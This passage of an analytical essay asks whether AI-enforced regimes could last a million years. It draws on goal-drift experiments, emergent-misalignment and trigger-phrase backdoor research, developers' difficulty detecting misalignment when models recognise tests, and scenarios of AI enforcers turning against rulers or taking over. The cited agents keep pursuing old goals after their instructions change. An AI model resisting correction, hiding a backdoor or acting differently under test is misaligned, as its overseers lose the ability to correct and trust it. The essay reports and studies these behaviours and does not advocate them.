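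Newer models did much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 simulated quarters in any model tested except GPT-4o mini, the oldest. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the instructions.

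A regime that replaces a disloyal enforcer with a fresh copy might therefore not solve the problem. If the copy has to continue its predecessor's work, it may pick up the same habits from the files it inherits.

An AI agent can also keep pursuing an old goal after its instructions change. When Menon and colleagues changed an agent's instructions from maximising profit to minimising emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on maximising profit. AI enforcers with the same flaw might continue a mistaken policy after a ruler tried to correct it.

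Menon and colleagues also simulated a hospital emergency department. They told agents to put insured patients first, while messages from managers and the deaths of critically ill patients pushed the agents to treat the sickest first. The experiment counted an agent that gave in as having drifted, though many people would say it was right to treat the sickest first. Inheriting another agent's record had a very different effect in this setting, which is a reason not to generalise from the investment results.

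### Narrow training with broad effects

These experiments changed an agent's instructions or its record, but training changes the model itself, sometimes in ways its trainers did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers.

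The effect depended on the apparent purpose of the code, and it disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Betley and colleagues also produced a model that gave hostile answers only when a trigger phrase appeared, so a test without the phrase would have missed the problem.

Training enforcers to forge evidence might therefore change much more than their skill at forgery, but the change may be easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that predicted this kind of behaviour, and showed that further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model. This supports the defenders' hope that a regime could detect and repair drift, if it looked for the right pattern and still had trustworthy examples.

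### How far developers can rule out disloyalty

AI companies already have to judge whether their models are misaligned, meaning that the models' aims differ from those their developers intended. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the Claude models it covers. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the same problem.

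METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review but removed nothing from it.

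METR's reassurance depends on AI systems being too weak to do serious harm. A regime that relied on AI enforcers could not count on this, because it would need systems capable of running an army and catching conspirators.

Finnveden and colleagues can reply that a dominant institution would have an easier task than an AI company. It could use systems no more capable than humans. With no competitors, it could spend decades studying each system before using it. And it might accept enforcers whose values were only close to its own, as long as they never tried to overthrow it. METR judged that developers lacked adequate methods in 2026, but that is only weak evidence of what a rich and patient government could eventually achieve.

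### From short tests to centuries

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in 240 runs of the tests that required it to switch goals. Each run measured ten simulated quarters, for a total of 600 simulated years. By the usual statistical standard, no failures in 600 years is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.5 percent a year. To lower that limit to 7 in 10 million a year, the rate that gives an even chance of lasting a million years, researchers would need about 4.3 million simulated years without a failure.

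A rich regime could afford that many simulations, but simulated years are much less eventful than real ones. In Arike and colleagues' longest runs, each quarter took up roughly a thousand words, and nobody invented a new weapon or founded a religion. A test can include only situations its designers thought of, but the changes most likely to confuse an enforcer in the distant future are ones nobody today can describe.

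Short tests are better at finding weaknesses than at ruling them out. A single clear failure shows that a design can drift, and comparing designs shows which precautions help. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested resisted pressure that had swayed the older ones, and AI companies have released stronger models since. A skeptic therefore can't assume that these agents' faults will be permanent.

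The experiments also tested single agents, without the resets, supervisors and juries that Finnveden and colleagues propose. An agent that drifts in one run in a hundred might be safe enough in an institution that catches its mistakes, but if every agent drifts in the same run, the institution may not catch any of their mistakes.

### What might follow a failure

If only a few enforcers drifted, the loyal ones could reset them and the regime would continue. If many drifted in different directions, they might fight one another, with the population caught in between. A shared flaw could turn the whole force against the ruler at once, leaving him no loyal enforcers to stop it.

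If AI enforcers stopped obeying a dictator, the people he ruled would not necessarily be free. When Romania's army stopped obeying Ceaușescu, its soldiers were citizens who would have to live under whatever government came next. AI enforcers might have no such stake in how the population was treated. If machines already grew the food and made the weapons, people could not win concessions by going on strike or refusing to fight. Rule by the AI systems themselves is the more likely outcome, as Finnveden and colleagues warn.

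The skeptic's argument shows only that the aims of AI enforcers could change, and gives no reason to expect a change for the better. Enforcers could become kinder. For example, systems trained on human writing might come to side with the people they police.

Either way, the original regime would have ended without making its founders' values permanent. The enforcers would inherit the regime's stored copies, supervisors and juries, and could use them to keep their own aims from drifting further.

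## Whether a regime can remove every risk at once

A regime could fall if either its ruler changed his mind or its enforcers became less loyal. Finnveden and colleagues offer a solution to each danger, but to last a million years, a regime would need all the solutions to work at the same time without undermining one another.

### Adding the hazards together

If several independent dangers threaten a regime and any one of them can end it, the regime survives only by surviving them all. The chances of survival therefore multiply, which means that the cumulative hazards add:

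S = e^(−H₁) × e^(−H₂) × … = e^(−(H₁ + H₂ + …))

Engineers use the same rule for a machine that stops when any part fails. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001), a technical letter on reliability, notes that the machine's failure rate is the sum of its parts' failure rates, whatever pattern each part's failures follow. If the rates are constant, the machine's average lifespan is 1 divided by that sum, a result students prove in Auburn University's *Dynamic Models*.

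How long a regime lasts depends mostly on its largest remaining risk. Suppose factions have a 1 percent chance of ending a regime each year, drifting enforcers 0.1 percent and natural disasters 0.01 percent. The total is 1.11 percent, so the regime lasts 90 years on average. Eliminating both drift and disasters would raise that to only 100 years. Eliminating factions would raise it to about 900, and drift would then be the main danger.

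Dictators are a real example of how removing one risk leaves others in place. In *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Sandberg says that dictators stay in power for about 12 years on average, and that he found they would gain only four more if they didn't age. If the risks were constant over time, ending ageing would lower a dictator's total risk of losing power from about 8.3 to 6.3 percent a year. At the lower rate, an unageing Stalin would have had about a 2 percent chance of still ruling in 2018, whereas Bryan Caplan had put the chance at 80 percent. Sandberg's data suggest that 2 percent is too low for Stalin, because the risk falls once a dictator has got rid of his competitors, but Caplan's figure requires a risk of only about 0.3 percent a year.

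*Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies the multiplication to whole civilisations. If the share of civilisations that survive each threat is equally likely to be anything from none to all, the chance of surviving N independent threats, before considering any evidence, is 1 in 2ᴺ, or 1 in 128 for seven threats. A skeptic could list seven ways for a regime to fall and quote that number, but it depends on how the skeptic divides up the threats. Listing coups by generals and coups by ministers separately would halve the calculated chance of survival, even though the regime would be no less safe.

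### Shared causes and shared remedies

Hazards can be added together only if they are independent. NIST, the American standards agency, states this assumption in *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, and also assumes that the first failure ends the system.

Dangers to a regime often have a common cause. A lost war might turn the generals against the ruler and bring crowds into the streets. Suppose coups and revolts each have a 1 percent chance of ending the regime in a given year, but half of each risk comes from the same wars. The combined risk is then 1.5 percent rather than 2 percent, because adding the two would count the wars twice.

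Common causes make safeguards less reliable because one event can disable several at once, just as a jury of 101 AI judges would fail if they all shared a flaw. Engineers use the term "beta factor" for the share of a part's failures that come from such events. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default way to model common causes in safety standards.

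*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) gives the chance that data will survive forever if copies of them fail independently. Suppose someone starts with one copy, adds another each year and replaces any that are lost. Even if each copy has a 50 percent chance of being destroyed every year, the data have a 29 percent chance of surviving forever. Most of the danger comes in the first few years, so starting with ten copies raises the chance to 99.8 percent. But if there is a constant yearly chance, however small, of losing all the copies together, the data will eventually be lost.

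One remedy can also address several risks. Loyal AI enforcers would protect a ruler from coups, revolts and deserting soldiers, so the regime wouldn't need separate luck to avoid each one, and 1 in 128 is too pessimistic. But if the enforcers failed, all those dangers would return together. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that successful AI would leave authoritarian governments with software they can't control and a growing number of redundant, disaffected citizens. The citizens might pose little threat while the enforcers stayed loyal, but if the enforcers became disloyal, the regime would face both problems at once.

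### When a regime could last forever

The regime's chance of surviving is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. If H grows without limit, this chance falls towards zero. For the regime to have some chance of never ending, the hazard must fall towards zero fast enough that H stays finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this condition for the survival of civilisation, and it applies equally to a regime.

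A regime might have a hazard of 1 percent a year for its first 50 years, with the hazard halving every 50 years after that. The first 50 years add 0.5 to the cumulative hazard, the next 50 add 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. The total approaches 1, so the regime's chance of never ending is e^(−1), or 37 percent.

Now suppose the hazard is again 1 percent for 50 years, but then falls only in inverse proportion to the regime's age, halving each time the age doubles. It is 0.5 percent at 100 years, 0.25 percent at 200 and 0.125 percent at 400. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so every doubling of the regime's age adds the same amount, about 0.35, to the cumulative hazard. The total therefore has no limit, and the regime is certain to end even though its hazard approaches zero.

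The table compares these two regimes with one whose hazard halves every 50 years but also includes a constant floor of 1 in 100,000 a year.

| Hazard after the first 50 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 100,000 years | A million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 50 years | 37% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Falls in proportion to elapsed time | 14% | 1.4% | 0.4% | None |
| Halves every 50 years, plus the floor | 36% | 14% | 1 in 60,000 | None |

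The floor makes almost no difference in the first thousand years, so someone who watched the regime only during that time would have almost no way of telling whether the floor was there. Over a million years, the floor adds 10 to the cumulative hazard, far more than everything else combined.

### Lock-in escape velocity

In MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, rulers use each period of security to win a longer one. This amounts to claiming that a regime could follow a path like the one in the table's top row.

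Longer periods alone would not give a regime any chance of lasting forever. If each period is twice as long as the last but the risk of failure stays at 10 percent per period, the risk per year falls only in inverse proportion to elapsed time, and the regime is certain to end. If the risk instead halved with each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of never ending. MacAskill gives no probabilities, so his argument fits either pattern.

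The rulers need not have planned any of this. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* points out that a group might at first secure only its own position and later start to lock in laws or values. The essay also describes a benign version, in which countries agree on a constitution for one year and then decide whether they need more time. Each renewal gives them a way out, which a dictator who wanted to last would try to remove.

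MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have achieved something like this. Their liberal values have lasted more than 250 years in modified form, and they could last much longer if the United States built AI-enforced institutions around them. But he chose this example knowing the values had survived. Half of national constitutions have lasted less than about 19 years, though their drafters also hoped to shape the future.

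### What could make the hazard keep falling

Growing wealth is one possible reason. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, new technology makes people richer and raises the risk of a catastrophe, which they can lower by giving up some consumption. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so it can make sense to spend a growing share of output on safety. Risk may then rise for a time and fall afterwards. They write the hazard as

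δ = c × A^α × x^β

where A is the most that people could consume, x is the share they actually consume, and c, α and β are constants. Suppose α is 1, β is 2 and A grows by 2 percent a year. If people cut x in proportion to A^(−3/4), their consumption still grows by about 0.5 percent a year, while the hazard falls by about 1 percent of its value each year. Starting from a hazard of 1 percent, the cumulative hazard approaches 1, which again leaves a 37 percent chance of lasting forever.

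The model is about catastrophes that end civilisation, and a ruler may find it harder to buy protection from a rival than from an epidemic. Its formula also allows enough spending to bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero. So it shows how a regime could pay for ever greater safety if such safety were available, which a skeptic doubts.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that once rulers had set up the central enforcement and constant checks on AI systems that they might need just to survive, making the regime several orders of magnitude more stable might take few extra resources. But the authors acknowledge that other factors could make each further improvement take more resources.

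### What could create a floor

The skeptic's argument requires a danger that the regime can't keep reducing. Natural disasters are a weak candidate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, and an AI-run regime should be harder to destroy. Even with a constant annual risk of 1 in 870,000 added to the hazard that halves every 50 years, the regime would have a 12 percent chance of lasting a million years.

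Better candidates are a ruler who remains free to change course, a flaw that every copy of an AI system shares, and a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. Money doesn't obviously reduce any of these. An accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, shows how experts can miss the worst case. In September 2008 an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. According to Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, the flow substantially exceeded that of the worst credible accident in an earlier risk analysis. The operators then revised their estimates and improved their protection. A defender can cite this as evidence that institutions learn from surprises, though that applies only to surprises they survive.

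If the risk of a regime ending never fell below 1 in 100 million a year, the regime would be certain to end eventually, but this floor would lower its chance of lasting a million years by only about 1 percent in relative terms. Showing that some such floor exists is therefore enough to refute the claim that a regime could last forever, but not the claim that it could last a million years. To refute the second claim, the skeptic would have to show that the risk must stay near or above 1 in a million a year, which nobody has done. The defender has a similar problem, because even if the risk fell steadily for several centuries, we could not tell from that where it would stop falling.

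### Relying on one mind

A sole ruler has no colleagues who might expel him, but the regime then depends on him staying committed to it. The best solution is probably to replace the ruler with a constitution. In MacAskill's design, a dominant power builds an AI whose goal is to enforce a constitution, stores copies of it in several places, and reloads the original to check whether later versions have kept to that goal. He compares reloading the original to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

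This removes the danger that a human ruler will grow tired of his own regime, though it requires someone to accept being bound. But the regime would still rely on one mind, even if that mind had many copies. Eubanks argues that an intelligent system that can rewrite itself may be unable to guarantee its own survival. A robot whose most important rule is never to destroy itself may have to change its other rules as the world changes, and one change may lead to another. To be sure it would never drop its most important rule, it would have to work out where every such series of changes could lead.

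The mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Eubanks concludes that no general method can determine whether a self-modifying robot will destroy itself. As he acknowledges, this doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, so a regime could use only designs simple enough to check. That would make the conflict manageable for an AI that couldn't rewrite its own goal, but the conflict would remain for a human ruler and for any AI with enough freedom to redesign itself.

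### Resetting AI systems without losing what they learn

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also suggest resetting AI enforcers to a saved snapshot of a loyal model. This limits drift but erases whatever the enforcers have learned since it was saved.

Finnveden and colleagues describe a way for a regime to keep useful knowledge when it resets its enforcers. For each new skill, the regime could experiment to find the smallest change that would teach a trusted AI system that skill, then test the changed system thoroughly. If the system passed, the regime could make it the new snapshot. Each reset would erase most of what an enforcer had experienced and keep only the tested skills.

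Any change of aims that the tests missed would become permanent, because every later reset would restore it. Suppose the regime approved ten new skills a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying such a change. The yearly risk would be about 1 in 10,000, and within about 7,000 years the snapshot's aims would more likely than not have changed. Keeping the original snapshot for comparison would help catch obvious changes, but the original might misjudge skills that depended on facts it had never learned.

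Eubanks sees the same difficulty with self-copying space probes. They may fail if they can't adapt to unexpected conditions, but if they can, they may evolve into competitors of the civilisation that built them. He thinks there may be no safe level of adaptability in between. A regime has an advantage because it can supervise its AI systems more closely than a civilisation can supervise distant probes. The conflict would be small in a world where hardly anything changed, but a regime that had to keep learning would keep adding to the risk.

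### Stopping new technology too early

Stopping technological progress would remove most of the need to learn. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that it would also prevent advances that reduce existing dangers. If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, stopping progress holds the hazard constant, and any constant hazard is eventually fatal. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in catastrophe.

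A regime could reduce this problem by waiting longer before it stops research. If its hazard started at 1 percent a year and halved every 50 years, stopping after 500 years would fix the hazard at about 1 in 100,000 a year and give the regime a 1 in 47,000 chance of lasting a million years. Stopping after 750 years would fix it at about 1 in 3.3 million and raise that chance to 27 percent. The extra 250 years would be worth it unless the research was very dangerous.

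The regime might do better still by stopping only dangerous research while continuing to improve safety. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as the inverse square of time. The cumulative hazard is finite if technology stands still, but infinite if technology grows faster than linearly, which makes survival impossible.

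That example assumes that people can improve safety without advancing the rest of technology. This seems plausible for deflecting asteroids, but less so for AI, where a better system for catching hackers may also be better at hacking. Still, stopping research late removes most of the conflict for a regime meant to last a million years, though not for one meant to last forever, because the hazard would have to keep falling after research had stopped.

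### One centre or several

A single authority prevents rival parts of a regime from fighting each other, but a mistake or hack at the centre can then affect the whole regime. The regime could appoint several interpreters, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest. It could also divide power among several centres, each with different hardware and software and enough resources to rebuild the others.

Every additional centre could also betray the regime. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, similarly argues that adding security forces at American nuclear sites may make them less secure. Guards who can protect dangerous material can also get close to it. If a regime had ten centres, each powerful enough to overthrow it and each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning disloyal in a given year, the yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000. Requiring several centres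 to agree before anyone used force would lower that risk, unless the centres shared a flaw.

Distance could help prevent shared failures. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a civilisation spread over a few star systems that are close enough to communicate with a delay of a few years. A war in one system would not immediately reach the others, and they could inspect any software from that system before running it. But if two centres were four light-years apart, each would wait at least eight years for an answer from the other, and one could drift or rebel years before the other noticed.

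Eubanks favours many varied copies over a single intelligent system, because life has lasted so long by spreading and diversifying. It doesn't matter in that approach which copies survive, but a regime with fixed values lasts only if the surviving centres keep those values. The centres can differ in their machines and energy supplies, but they must share a goal and some way of correcting one another. A bad correction can spread to all of them if they accept each other's changes, but if they refuse, the others can repair a faulty centre only by force.
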